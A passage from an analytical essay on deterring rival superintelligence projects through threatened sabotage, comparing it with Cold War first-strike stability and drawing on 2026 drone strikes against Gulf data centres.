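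Stokes puts infiltration and cyberattack below bombing, as the MAIM proposal does, but he ranks them by how likely they are to cause a war. A cyberattack on a power plant could be less escalatory than a bomb on a remote data centre and still harm many more civilians, so a government that followed his ranking would not necessarily choose the attack that spared the most people.

### Counterproliferation

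Much of this may be better called "counterproliferation", which means military or covert efforts to stop a state from acquiring dangerous weapons, or to undo its progress, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Neither a reactor under construction nor a training run can kill anyone in another country. The American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme that Hendrycks and Khoja use as a comparison are also counterproliferation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "nonproliferation" to mean keeping AI away from rogue actors, and treat rivalry between great powers as a matter of deterrence. But the sabotage they describe is much the same kind of act as an attack on an unfinished bomb programme.

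Attacks on the same data centre could be counterproliferation at one time and counterforce at another. If China were still training an AGI there, an American attack would be counterproliferation. If China had finished the AGI and was using it there to run cyber weapons, the attack would be counterforce in nearly the full sense. Stokes separates the period when a state is on the cusp of AGI from the period when it possesses AGI, but warns that the two might blur together if nobody can see exactly when AGI arrives. The attacker might then not know which kind of attack it was making.

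| Rung of the ladder | Description that fits best | Likely harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Neither label, since it only gathers information | None directly |
| Covert sabotage of training | Counterproliferation | Little, unless malicious code spreads |
| Theft of model weights | Neither label, since the owner keeps the model | Little at first |
| Overt cyberattacks | Counterproliferation, or counterforce if a system is already in military use | Lost services; blackouts if the attack hits power plants |
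| Physical strikes | Same as for overt cyberattacks | Deaths among staff, lost services, blackouts |
| Broader hostilities | Partly countervalue if they reach the wider economy | Potentially very large |

The lower rungs can still be harmful and hard to justify, even if they are called counterproliferation. Unlike a counterforce strike, which hits a weapon that exists, counterproliferation relies on a forecast that somebody will build a weapon and might use it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected to Stokes's kinetic option on roughly these grounds, calling it reckless to strike Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in future.

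AI deterrence as a whole is not counterforce-only, because the top rung of its escalation ladder threatens unnamed non-AI assets. Threatening military bases would be ordinary counterforce, but threatening ports, banks or the national grid would be countervalue. A rival that does not know which of these a saboteur has in mind cannot safely assume that its people will be spared.

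## Can the threat of losing an AI project deter as the threat to cities did?

Under mutual assured destruction, a government could keep everything it had by not attacking. Moscow, for example, would have lost most of its cities if it had attacked. AI deterrence offers a worse bargain, because a state that complies has to abandon its bid for superintelligence, which is the same thing it might lose to sabotage if it defied the threat.

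In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even a credible threat of this kind might not deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that a state that halts its AI development is essentially as badly off as one that is sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. A government therefore has good reason to continue, since stopping would certainly end its project and continuing only might.

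The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that complying means giving up AI development altogether and that the saboteur would do nothing worse than end the project. Both assumptions can be challenged.

### When racing pays

Suppose that success is worth V to the racing state, the project costs C, and sabotage works with probability s. Assume for now that sabotage leaves the project worthless but does its owner no other harm, and that a state that stays out of the race neither gains nor loses. The racer spends C whether or not sabotage works and wins V with probability 1 − s, so racing is better than staying out when (1 − s)V is greater than C.

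If the prize is worth V = 100 and racing costs C = 5, racing is worthwhile as long as the probability of successful sabotage, s, is below 0.95. Even at s = 0.9, the racer expects 10 from the prize and spends 5, so there is still an incentive to race.

The numbers are invented, but the success rate needed for deterrence depends on the ratio of the prize to the cost. If the prize were worth 200, sabotage would have to succeed more than 97.5 percent of the time. If it were worth 20, a success rate above 75 percent would be enough.

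C should include only money the state has not yet spent, because stopping does not recover the rest. When only 1 of the original 5 is left to spend, s has to exceed 0.99. The threat therefore weakens as the project nears completion, when rivals would be most alarmed. C may also fall over time. One reader of Delaney's original post calculated that if training became about three times more efficient each year, a model that cost a billion dollars to train would cost about 4 million dollars to train five years later.

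If the saboteur also punishes the racer with a further loss of 50 whenever the sabotage works, then at s = 0.9 the racer expects to gain 10 from the prize, spend 5 on the project and lose another 45. Racing is now worth −40, and its expected value is negative once s passes about 0.63.

| What sabotage does to the racer (V = 100, C = 5) | Racing pays until s passes |
|---|---|
| Ends the project | 0.95 |
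| Ends the project and destroys ordinary AI services worth 20 | 0.79 |
| Ends the project and brings a further punishment of 50 | 0.63 |
| Delays the project, leaving a prize worth 10 | No value of s is enough |

The calculation also assumed that a government loses nothing by staying out of the race. If it believes that its rival will win once it stops, complying also carries an expected loss. When that loss exceeds C, no rate of successful sabotage will deter by itself, because even certain failure is a smaller loss than standing aside. MAIM's defenders can answer that the rival would be under the same threat. *Against racing to AGI* describes the intended result as a reciprocal slowdown. That works only if each government trusts sabotage to hold the other back, and such trust is harder to establish when one side is more exposed to sabotage.

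### How big the prize looks

V is a matter of belief, and governments seem to disagree about it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites doubts that winning would be decisive, including those of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

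Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If these assessments are right, V is fairly low in Beijing. A threat of sabotage might then work quite well, but there would be little for it to prevent. If Chinese leaders came to see superintelligence as decisive, the threat would matter far more but be less likely to work.

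Fear of losing control gives a government a reason to hold back. If it saw an even chance of its own superintelligence escaping, and thought this would be as bad as success would be good, it would expect no net gain from the project and would not need a threat from anyone else to stop.

### Abecassis's seven conditions

Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, drew up a checklist for successful deterrence, relying partly on Mazarr's earlier work. The conditions are:

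- The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
- The deterring state can monitor the red line.
- The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
- The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
- The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to do so.
- The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
- The rival responds to costs and benefits.

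Abecassis considers the red lines MAIM's biggest problem, partly because the proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and it gets them only if the threat already works. He thinks states could avoid this circularity by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. He acknowledges that this resembles blackmail and thinks it may have no precedent.

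Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is spread among different operators and may differ in design, so its owners could probably contain an attack before it reached most of their machines. He also reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which players act out an AI crisis, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Development slowed, but he had not seen it halt. He admits that the sample is small, and a game can show only what its players and designers think sabotage would do.

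The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, is unsure that sabotage would reliably gain even a few months, or that a few months would matter much. But the value of a delay depends on how far behind the saboteur is. If the saboteur is six months behind and keeps working, a six-month delay erases the leader's advantage. And if a recursion can turn a few months into an enormous lead, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, losing those months could mean losing that lead. This answers Mowshowitz's doubt better for a close second such as China than for Russia, which might need years to catch up.

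Abecassis thinks delay is too weak a deterrent, so he concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, including attacks on non-AI assets. He considers this much more dangerous because strategists usually find denial more stable than punishment.

He also gives a reason to think the racing condition overstates the temptation. Governments, like people, are often averse to risk. In the example with s = 0.9, the racer has a 90% chance of losing its investment and a 10% chance of a huge win. A cautious leader might refuse that gamble even though its expected value is positive. But fear of the rival could make the same leader reckless. In the United States, private firms do most of the racing, and the government might let them continue because it worries that any intervention would lose the lead.

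### A threat that is easier to believe

A threat to destroy cities is hard to believe, because carrying it out would not undo the attack, but it can deter without being very believable. Suppose a government would gain 100 from an attack and lose 10,000 from retaliation. It should hold back if it sees more than a 1 percent chance of retaliation. A threat that would only end an AI project has to be close to certain, because the loss is so much smaller. In the earlier example, it needed a 95 percent chance of success.

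The threat to sabotage an AI project is in one respect more credible than the threat to destroy cities, because sabotage is useful in itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI regimes, notes that nations have often sabotaged rivals' military technology. It suggests that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development, though it is very uncertain whether such a regime is likely or would be stable.

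The saboteur must also be able to do what it threatens. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China can, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong if the aim is to cripple a whole national AI programme, but weaker if the aim is to stop one training run at a few enormous sites. But he adds that a state could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first, so one that moved fast enough could escape the threat.

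States may also be unwilling to sabotage a rival's project, since the rival's own threats might deter them, as Wildeford and Delaney pointed out. Mowshowitz points to nuclear proliferation, where North Korea and others correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop them. Their weapons programmes were much easier to recognise as dangerous than an AI project would be. In the nuclear standoff between the superpowers, nobody doubted that the missiles could destroy cities, but people did doubt that a president would fire them. With AI projects, people can doubt both that sabotage would work and that a president would order it, though a covert cyberattack would presumably be much easier to order than a nuclear launch.

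Adding punishment makes the threat more severe, but the rival may again doubt that it would be carried out. Suppose the rival sees the punishment of 50 as a separate event that may or may not follow. At s = 0.9, racing was worth 5, so a chance of punishment above 10 percent is enough to deter. At s = 0.5, racing is worth 45, so the chance has to exceed 90 percent. A state that can sabotage effectively can therefore deter even if the rival largely doubts the threat of further punishment. *Against racing to AGI* describes the opposite case, in which AI projects become highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend solely on threats of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

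### Changing how a rival races

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence. They argue that even if a rival were determined to race whatever the consequences, other states could still aim their threats at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, giving the rival a reason to choose safer ones. The rival would also have to devote resources to protecting its project, leaving less for research.

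The racing condition supports part of this reply. Suppose a recursion offers a prize of 100 with a 90% chance of successful sabotage, while a slower method offers 60 with a 20% chance. If each costs 5, the recursion is worth 5 and the slower method is worth 43. The rival would choose the slower method even though racing would still be profitable. This depends on the difference between the two risks, so the saboteur has to be able to tell the methods apart and must largely leave the slower one alone. A government that sabotaged every advanced project it could reach would lose this influence over the rival's choice.

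The reply also exposes a weakness in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's argument. MAIM does not ask states to halt all AI development. A state that avoided a recursion could keep its other models and the businesses that depend on them, all of which it might lose in a heavy attack. It would therefore lose much less by complying than by being sabotaged. But that is true only if the saboteur threatens more than the recursion. Spoiling one training run would leave the rest of the programme intact, so a determined racer has least reason to fear the attacks that do least harm to bystanders.

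Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing when they say that a rival that protected its project and carried on despite milder attacks would confirm its belligerent intentions. Companies protect their systems against thieves and other criminals, and a government might want to protect a project it considered purely commercial, especially after an attack.

They add that they do not believe a state would in practice pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected this response. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how leaders would weigh the benefits of superintelligence against the risks.

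### Whether the Americans would back down

Delaney addresses that prediction more directly in the reasons for his three estimates. He estimated a 70 percent chance that China will fear disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it will then cause a serious delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down, which gives about a 25 percent chance of all three.

He bases the 70 percent on the prospect of a recursion and on his expectation that Chinese intelligence will follow American progress closely. An American system that escaped control would be no better for China than American dominance. He does not go higher because influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and because even a well-informed government may fail to foresee what an unprecedented technology will do.

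Delaney thinks China would have a powerful motive for sabotage, because states put their own sovereignty first and no American promise could bind a United States that had already become dominant. But China would also fear retaliation. Its long-range missiles apparently cannot carry out a strike that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear, so even a conventional attack on a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear war. Delaney finds the strategic case for sabotage strong but suspects that Chinese leaders would find it hard, psychologically and institutionally, to begin.

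Readers of his original post disagreed with his estimates in both directions. One put the first at 90 percent and thought low-level sabotage about 95 percent likely, but gave direct strikes only 20 percent. Another put the first well below 70 percent, because Chinese technology executives could always assure the Party's leaders that they were only slightly behind. Most of the disagreement is about what a small group of leaders in Beijing would believe, and neither reader had inside knowledge.

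Delaney's final 60 percent matters most for the size of the threat. He expects the American public to care little about achieving dominance and a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. He also allows that hawks might treat backing down as weakness, that the project might continue in protected or scattered sites, and that Washington might dismiss Chinese warnings as bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. But in his account the United States gives way mainly because it fears a world war, and much less because it might lose some data centres, so most of the deterrent force would come from the danger to American cities.

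He adds that Washington would find it easier to back down if China offered to limit its own AI in return. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he expects the United States would probably escalate.

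## Does targeting rival AI projects recreate the first-strike problem of the Cold War?

Delaney expects Washington to back down mainly because it fears a world war, so the effect of AI deterrence depends partly on how such a war might begin. Cold War strategists worried that a war neither government wanted could start because each side feared losing its weapons to a surprise attack. Many thought counterforce weapons made this more likely, which is why Schelling considered accurate missiles provocative. Sabotage of AI projects also targets the source of a rival's power, so it might create a similar danger.

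### Wohlstetter's vulnerable bombers

When Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* for RAND in 1958, bombers made up most of the American nuclear force and spent nearly all their time on the ground. According to congressional hearings in 1956, the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready for combat.

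Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. One Soviet intercontinental missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars might destroy an unprotected squadron. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. The United States could not solve this problem by buying more bombers and bases.

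The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that attacking a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be folly, even for an attacker with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would probably never reach the attacker. He put a bomber's chance of surviving such an attack at about one in a million if the bombers stood at ten different points, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside a bomb crater.

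Bases near the Soviet Union were more vulnerable than bases in the United States. The Soviets might deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on them as they could at intercontinental range, and the bases would get very little warning. The Air Force had already recalled many bombers to the United States for this reason. Wohlstetter doubted that it made sense to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, where they would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

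He argued that Soviet leaders might reasonably strike first even if they were not eager for war. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders thought a surprise attack would keep their losses well below that, and otherwise faced a disastrous defeat abroad, a revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack, they might see striking first as the smaller risk.

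### Reciprocal fear

An American attack is on that list because each side's fear can feed the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so. Either could then shoot in self-defence. Schelling asked whether such fears could turn a small initial chance of attack into a large one, even between two rational players who understood their predicament.

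A government has more reason to strike first when its enemy's weapons are easier to destroy. Suppose it would lose 80 by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and nothing if peace holds. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p, so it should strike only when p is above 0.8. If the enemy's weapons became so easy to destroy that the government would lose only 20 by striking first, it should strike whenever p is above 0.2.

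If the enemy is in the same position, each government knows that the other will attack if it suspects a 20 percent chance of being attacked. A false radar warning or an unusual military exercise is then dangerous even when one government knows it is harmless, because the other may not. Each can become more suspicious just because it expects the other to be suspicious.

A country's ability to destroy enemy weapons can therefore make that country less safe. The online essay *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's remark that too great a capacity for surprise attack may lead the enemy to strike first to avoid being disarmed. In the same passage, Schelling mentions a paradox noticed by the physicist Leo Szilard. A government might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that the government is not preparing an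 attack.

Analysts soon tried to measure the danger. *Stability* (1958), an American paper on inspections against surprise attack, used a mathematical model of missile forces firing at one another. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) used the term "first-strike stability" for a situation in which neither superpower suspects the other of wanting to attack first, even in a crisis. Its method compares how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked being struck first, much like the 80 and 100 in the example above. The closer the two outcomes are, the less either side gains by striking first. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler presented the method at greater length in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

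### Two forces of 100 missiles

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos and no other nuclear weapons. A warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the attacker aims two warheads at a silo and they fail independently, the silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving. The attacker needs 200 warheads to cover all 100 silos, and about 4 will survive.

If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs to fire only 20 missiles. It still has 80, and the defender has 4.

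Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. If the attacker fires its whole force at two warheads per silo, it can target only 50 silos. About 2 of those survive, along with the 50 it didn't target, so the enemy has about 52 missiles left and the attacker has none. Aiming one warhead at each silo would leave the enemy about 20 missiles, but the attacker would still have none.

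| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile, two aimed at each silo | One warhead per missile, one aimed at each silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Defender's missiles left | About 4 | About 52 | About 20 |
| Defender's warheads left | About 40 | About 52 | About 20 |
| Attacker's warheads left | 800 | 0 | 0 |

When each missile carries ten warheads, the side that fires first ends up with 800 warheads to the other side's 40, so a side that waits may be left with the 40. Both sides are better off waiting when each missile carries one warhead.

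Cutting the number of missiles does not solve the problem. If both sides halve their forces to 50 missiles with ten warheads each, the attacker needs only 10 missiles to leave the defender with about 2. The attacker still has 20 times as many missiles as the defender, which can now retaliate with only about 20 warheads. Kent and colleagues found that merely reducing American and Soviet forces would do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapons and their basing mattered more than their number. They recommended combining cuts with better basing.

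Missile defence can increase the temptation to strike first. A system that could shoot down 40 warheads would barely affect an attack by 1,000, but it might stop everything the victim of a first strike had left. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that deploying nationwide defences in competition with the other superpower's offensive forces would generally erode first-strike stability, though they judged it robust at the time. The two forces in the example have no submarines, whereas the superpowers had many, and submarines at sea were much harder to destroy than silos.

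It is also debatable how tempting the first strike in the example would be, since 40 warheads could destroy many cities. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2021) is an American think tank sceptical that mutual vulnerability brings stability. Another of its articles quotes the physicist Sidney Drell's view that even a few nuclear detonations in populated areas would be ample deterrence. On that view, no sane government would attack in any of the three cases. In the 1970s, however, Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, feared that an American president left with a few weapons fit only for attacking cities might not dare to use them, because the Soviets would still have plenty to retaliate with.

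The American government acted on this arithmetic when the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review supported removing multiple warheads from land-based missiles to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first" (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

### American doctrine from "no cities" to Presidential Directive 59

American governments had nevertheless spent decades building weapons that could destroy other weapons. McNamara's "no cities" speech of 1962 gave priority to targeting enemy forces. The Pentagon then asked Kent, then a brigadier general, to study every way of limiting damage to the United States, including offensive weapons, missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes the main conclusion that whatever the United States spent on limiting damage, the Soviets could overwhelm its efforts for less money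 with a larger attack. This finding helped move policy towards a secure second strike.

The change affected what the Pentagon said it needed more than what it could hit. In 1970 the United States began deploying Minuteman missiles with three separately aimed warheads, and the Soviet Union later deployed missiles with as many as ten. In 1974 Richard Nixon approved National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which called for limited options that would let a president use some nuclear weapons without destroying Soviet society. In July 1980 Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on attacking Soviet forces, command systems and political leaders. It was meant to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win a nuclear war of any size. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, had commissioned Kent's study in the 1960s.

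NIPP says that the belief in stability through mutual vulnerability had "enormous influence on declared US policies". The war plans differed from those declared policies.

### The case that counterforce helps

Some scholars think the United States was right to pursue counterforce. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a country with nuclear superiority would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run greater risks in a crisis and is more likely to get its way. Even if he is right, the first-strike problem may remain, because that superiority can make the other side more afraid of losing its weapons.

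Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged the assumption that both sides had secure second-strike forces. *The End of MAD?* (2006) modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and found that it would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons, partly because American warheads had become more accurate while Russian forces had decayed. In later work, Lieber and Press argued that better sensors were also making mobile missiles and other hidden weapons easier to find. If they are right, a second-strike force that looks secure may become vulnerable without either side announcing a change.

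Austin Long and Brendan Green found in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States put great effort into tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War, often successfully. The US government was trying to escape mutual vulnerability even while many of its strategists praised it.

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but it is hard to tell how much of this was luck, so the outcome does not settle whether counterforce was less destabilising than Schelling feared. Kent's definition also depends on what each side perceives, so a capability that the Soviets did not fully know about would not have frightened them into striking first. It would have become more dangerous if they had discovered it during a crisis.

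### An AI project cannot be fired

A missile commander who expects an attack faces pressure to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive, which strategists call "use it or lose it". An AI project in the middle of training creates no equivalent pressure, because a half-trained model cannot be launched at an enemy. A government that learned of imminent sabotage could shut down a network or move staff, but it could not save the project by using the unfinished model.

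Sabotaging a rival's AI project first does little to protect one's own. A first strike on nuclear missiles destroys weapons that could have hit the attacker. But if China disabled an American training run, the United States could still use its hackers and missiles against Chinese data centres, unless China attacked those too. A government would therefore have little reason to sabotage a rival just to avoid being sabotaged first. Its main reason would be fear of the rival's project itself.

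On the other hand, a state that sabotages a rival's training run keeps its own AI project. An attacker with single-warhead missiles would have disarmed itself by striking first, which gave it a strong reason to wait. Whether a saboteur gains by going first depends on whether the victim can hit back before the saboteur's project succeeds.

A state can compare its expected losses as in the nuclear case. Suppose it would lose 100 if its rival reached superintelligence, and that sabotage would bring an expected loss of 30 because the rival might retaliate. Let p be the chance that the rival will succeed if left alone, and let s be the chance that sabotage prevents this. Sabotage reduces the expected loss from the rival's success by 100ps, so it is worthwhile when 100ps is greater than 30. If sabotage works half the time, the state should use it once it thinks the rival has more than a 60 percent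 chance of success.

This gives the rival an incentive to hurry, since it might finish before anyone is confident enough to attack. But moving faster also raises the other side's estimate of p. If both sides are racing, each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry and to sabotage, which is close to Schelling's multiplier. Racing would also leave less time to make the system safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to work with AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

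Fear of sabotage also encourages states to hide their projects, which can lead rivals to attack sooner. Suppose a state expects its rival to move a project somewhere that will cut s from 0.5 to 0.25. After the move, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of at most 25, even if the rival were certain to succeed, and would still cost 30. The state may therefore attack before the move a project that it would otherwise have watched for another year, though only if it already puts the rival's chance of success above 60 percent. Secrecy may also make it overestimate that chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect an AGI race to make projects more secretive anyway, because competitors want to protect their research ideas.

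A government could also try to escape sabotage by deploying its AI early. It might copy a new model to military sites or use it for cyber defence before testing it properly, reasoning that a system in wide use is harder to stop than one in a single data centre. It might also use the model to attack the rival's AI project. The model would then be a weapon that its owner had to use or lose. It would have to be good at hacking and useful before it was finished, so the danger probably grows as AI improves.

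AI could also revive the original first-strike problem by helping countries find one another's nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better intelligence could reveal where warheads, missiles and submarines are, and that even the impression of this capability might undermine mutual assured destruction. Nuclear powers would then move closer to hair-trigger alert, keeping weapons ready to launch within minutes, and would have to take increasingly ambiguous warning signs seriously. Sabotaging AI projects might prevent this, but a government that feared for its nuclear weapons might misread an attack on its data centres as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

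### The "hair-trigger balance" and the reply

Rehman and colleagues made the best-known version of the instability argument against MAIM in their RAND commentary. They wrote that because it would be so hard to know when a rival's AI had become critically dangerous, each side would watch the other almost paranoidly and might easily misunderstand what it saw. They warned that the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a passage Mazarr later repeated.

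The metaphor exaggerates the speed of the crisis. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but a large training run lasts weeks or months, so leaders would usually have time to talk and gather more evidence. They would have much less time if an intelligence recursion took only days, as Abecassis thinks possible. But Rehman and his co-authors are right about the ambiguity, which Wildeford and Delaney also saw as a weakness of MAIM.

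Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to become useful. Biology may be too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly, and new goods still have to be manufactured. If he is right, a hair trigger is less likely, because there will be no single moment at which a government must attack or accept defeat. He admits that leaders might act rashly if they believed the change would be sudden, whether or not it was, so his forecast reduces the danger only if leaders in Washington and Beijing share it.

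Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They agree that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and they accept a similar concern from another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, that sudden jumps in AI capability could catch states off guard. But they say both problems would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

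Their reply is convincing about where the incentive comes from. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the risks of any AI that states believe would bring decisive power, a conclusion that does not depend on MAIM. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* likewise warns that a side that thinks it is losing may see an existential threat and respond in extreme ways, even if it is mistaken.

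But policy can still increase or reduce a danger that exists anyway. Accurate warheads made silos vulnerable whatever doctrine a government announced, yet governments could still choose how many warheads to put on each missile. So MAIM has to be compared with other policies for the same race. Preparing to sabotage a rival's projects, and telling the rival so, gives it another reason to hurry and hide. Hendrycks and Khoja think that escalation ladders, talks about red lines and verification would more than offset this by turning unstructured pre-emption into something more stable.

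Inspections could reassure states about rivals that were not racing, but make it easier to attack those that were. In the earlier example, inspections that showed a saboteur exactly what to attack might raise s from 0.5 to 0.9. The state would then have reason to attack once it put its rival's chance of success above about 33 percent, instead of 60. But the same inspections might show that the rival was training an ordinary commercial model, which would reduce p almost to zero. Szilard's spies offered similar reassurance, since a government gains from tolerating them only if it has no attack to hide.

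Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry and would rely more on making the American AI industry resilient. A credible promise would give the leading country less reason to hurry or hide its work. But the country behind would still fear the leader's superintelligence just as much, so it would have the strongest reason to break the promise.

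## What would survive an attack on a national AI programme?

How much a country would gain by breaking such a promise depends on how much of its rival's AI programme it could destroy, and how quickly the rival could replace what it lost. Engineers can copy a model's weights within hours, but a chip factory takes years to build.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence about whether buildings would survive comes from the war that began in the Gulf on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against American and Israeli airstrikes by attacking Gulf states that host American forces. In early March its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, analysts thought the strikes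 were probably the first publicly confirmed case of combat damaging a giant data centre run by an American company.

The Iranian drones damaged the Amazon data centers and cut their power but did not level them. In some cases, the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which were meant to keep out intruders.

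AWS plans for accidents by dividing each of its regions into at least three separate zones, so that the rest of a region can take over if one site fails. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that Amazon could easily absorb the loss of one data centre but that losing several in a zone might leave too little capacity. The drones impaired two of the three UAE zones at once. A region's zones all lie within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can pass between them quickly, but this also puts them within reach of the same attack.

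Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing.

| Date in 2026 | State of the recovery |
|---|---|
| First days of March | AWS describes a local power problem, then confirms the strikes and says recovery could take at least a day |
| 3 March | AWS expects a "prolonged" recovery |
| April | Damage to a second zone in Bahrain takes the whole region offline |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones |
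| Late October | AWS is still replacing equipment in the UAE and plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 |

The early estimates come from Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware later reported that Amazon faced months of repairs, partly because shockwaves and fires had damaged sensitive equipment that the drones missed. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the September announcements. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its backup design could withstand.

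By September most customers had moved to other AWS regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. But the database company MongoDB told its customers, in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that they could not move their work in Bahrain to another region or even back it up. Whether a customer's data survived depended mostly on whether a copy existed elsewhere before the drone attack.

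Thousands of separate businesses shared the Gulf sites, and each could move on its own. A frontier AI project, meaning one training a model at the limit of what anyone can build, runs a single job across a huge number of chips, so its owner would need to find one place, or a few well-connected places, with enough free chips for all of it. On the other hand, Amazon had reasons not to hurry its repairs, since it could serve its customers from elsewhere and the buildings were in a war zone. A government that considered its AI project vital might spend far more to restart it. Sites in the United States or China might also be harder to hit with drones than those in a Gulf state across the water from Iran.

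The strikes show that even modest weapons can close a data centre for more than half a year without flattening it. They are weaker evidence of how long a superpower would take to recover.

### Buildings and electricity

The time it takes to build a new site gives another clue to the recovery time. Stargate UAE, a cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others, will cost $30 billion and use one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), construction began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. So a well-funded project with political backing was expected to take up to two years to get a fifth of its capacity running. Rebuilding on the same land could be quicker, since the owner would already have permits and a grid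 connection, but only if the attacker did not strike the site again.

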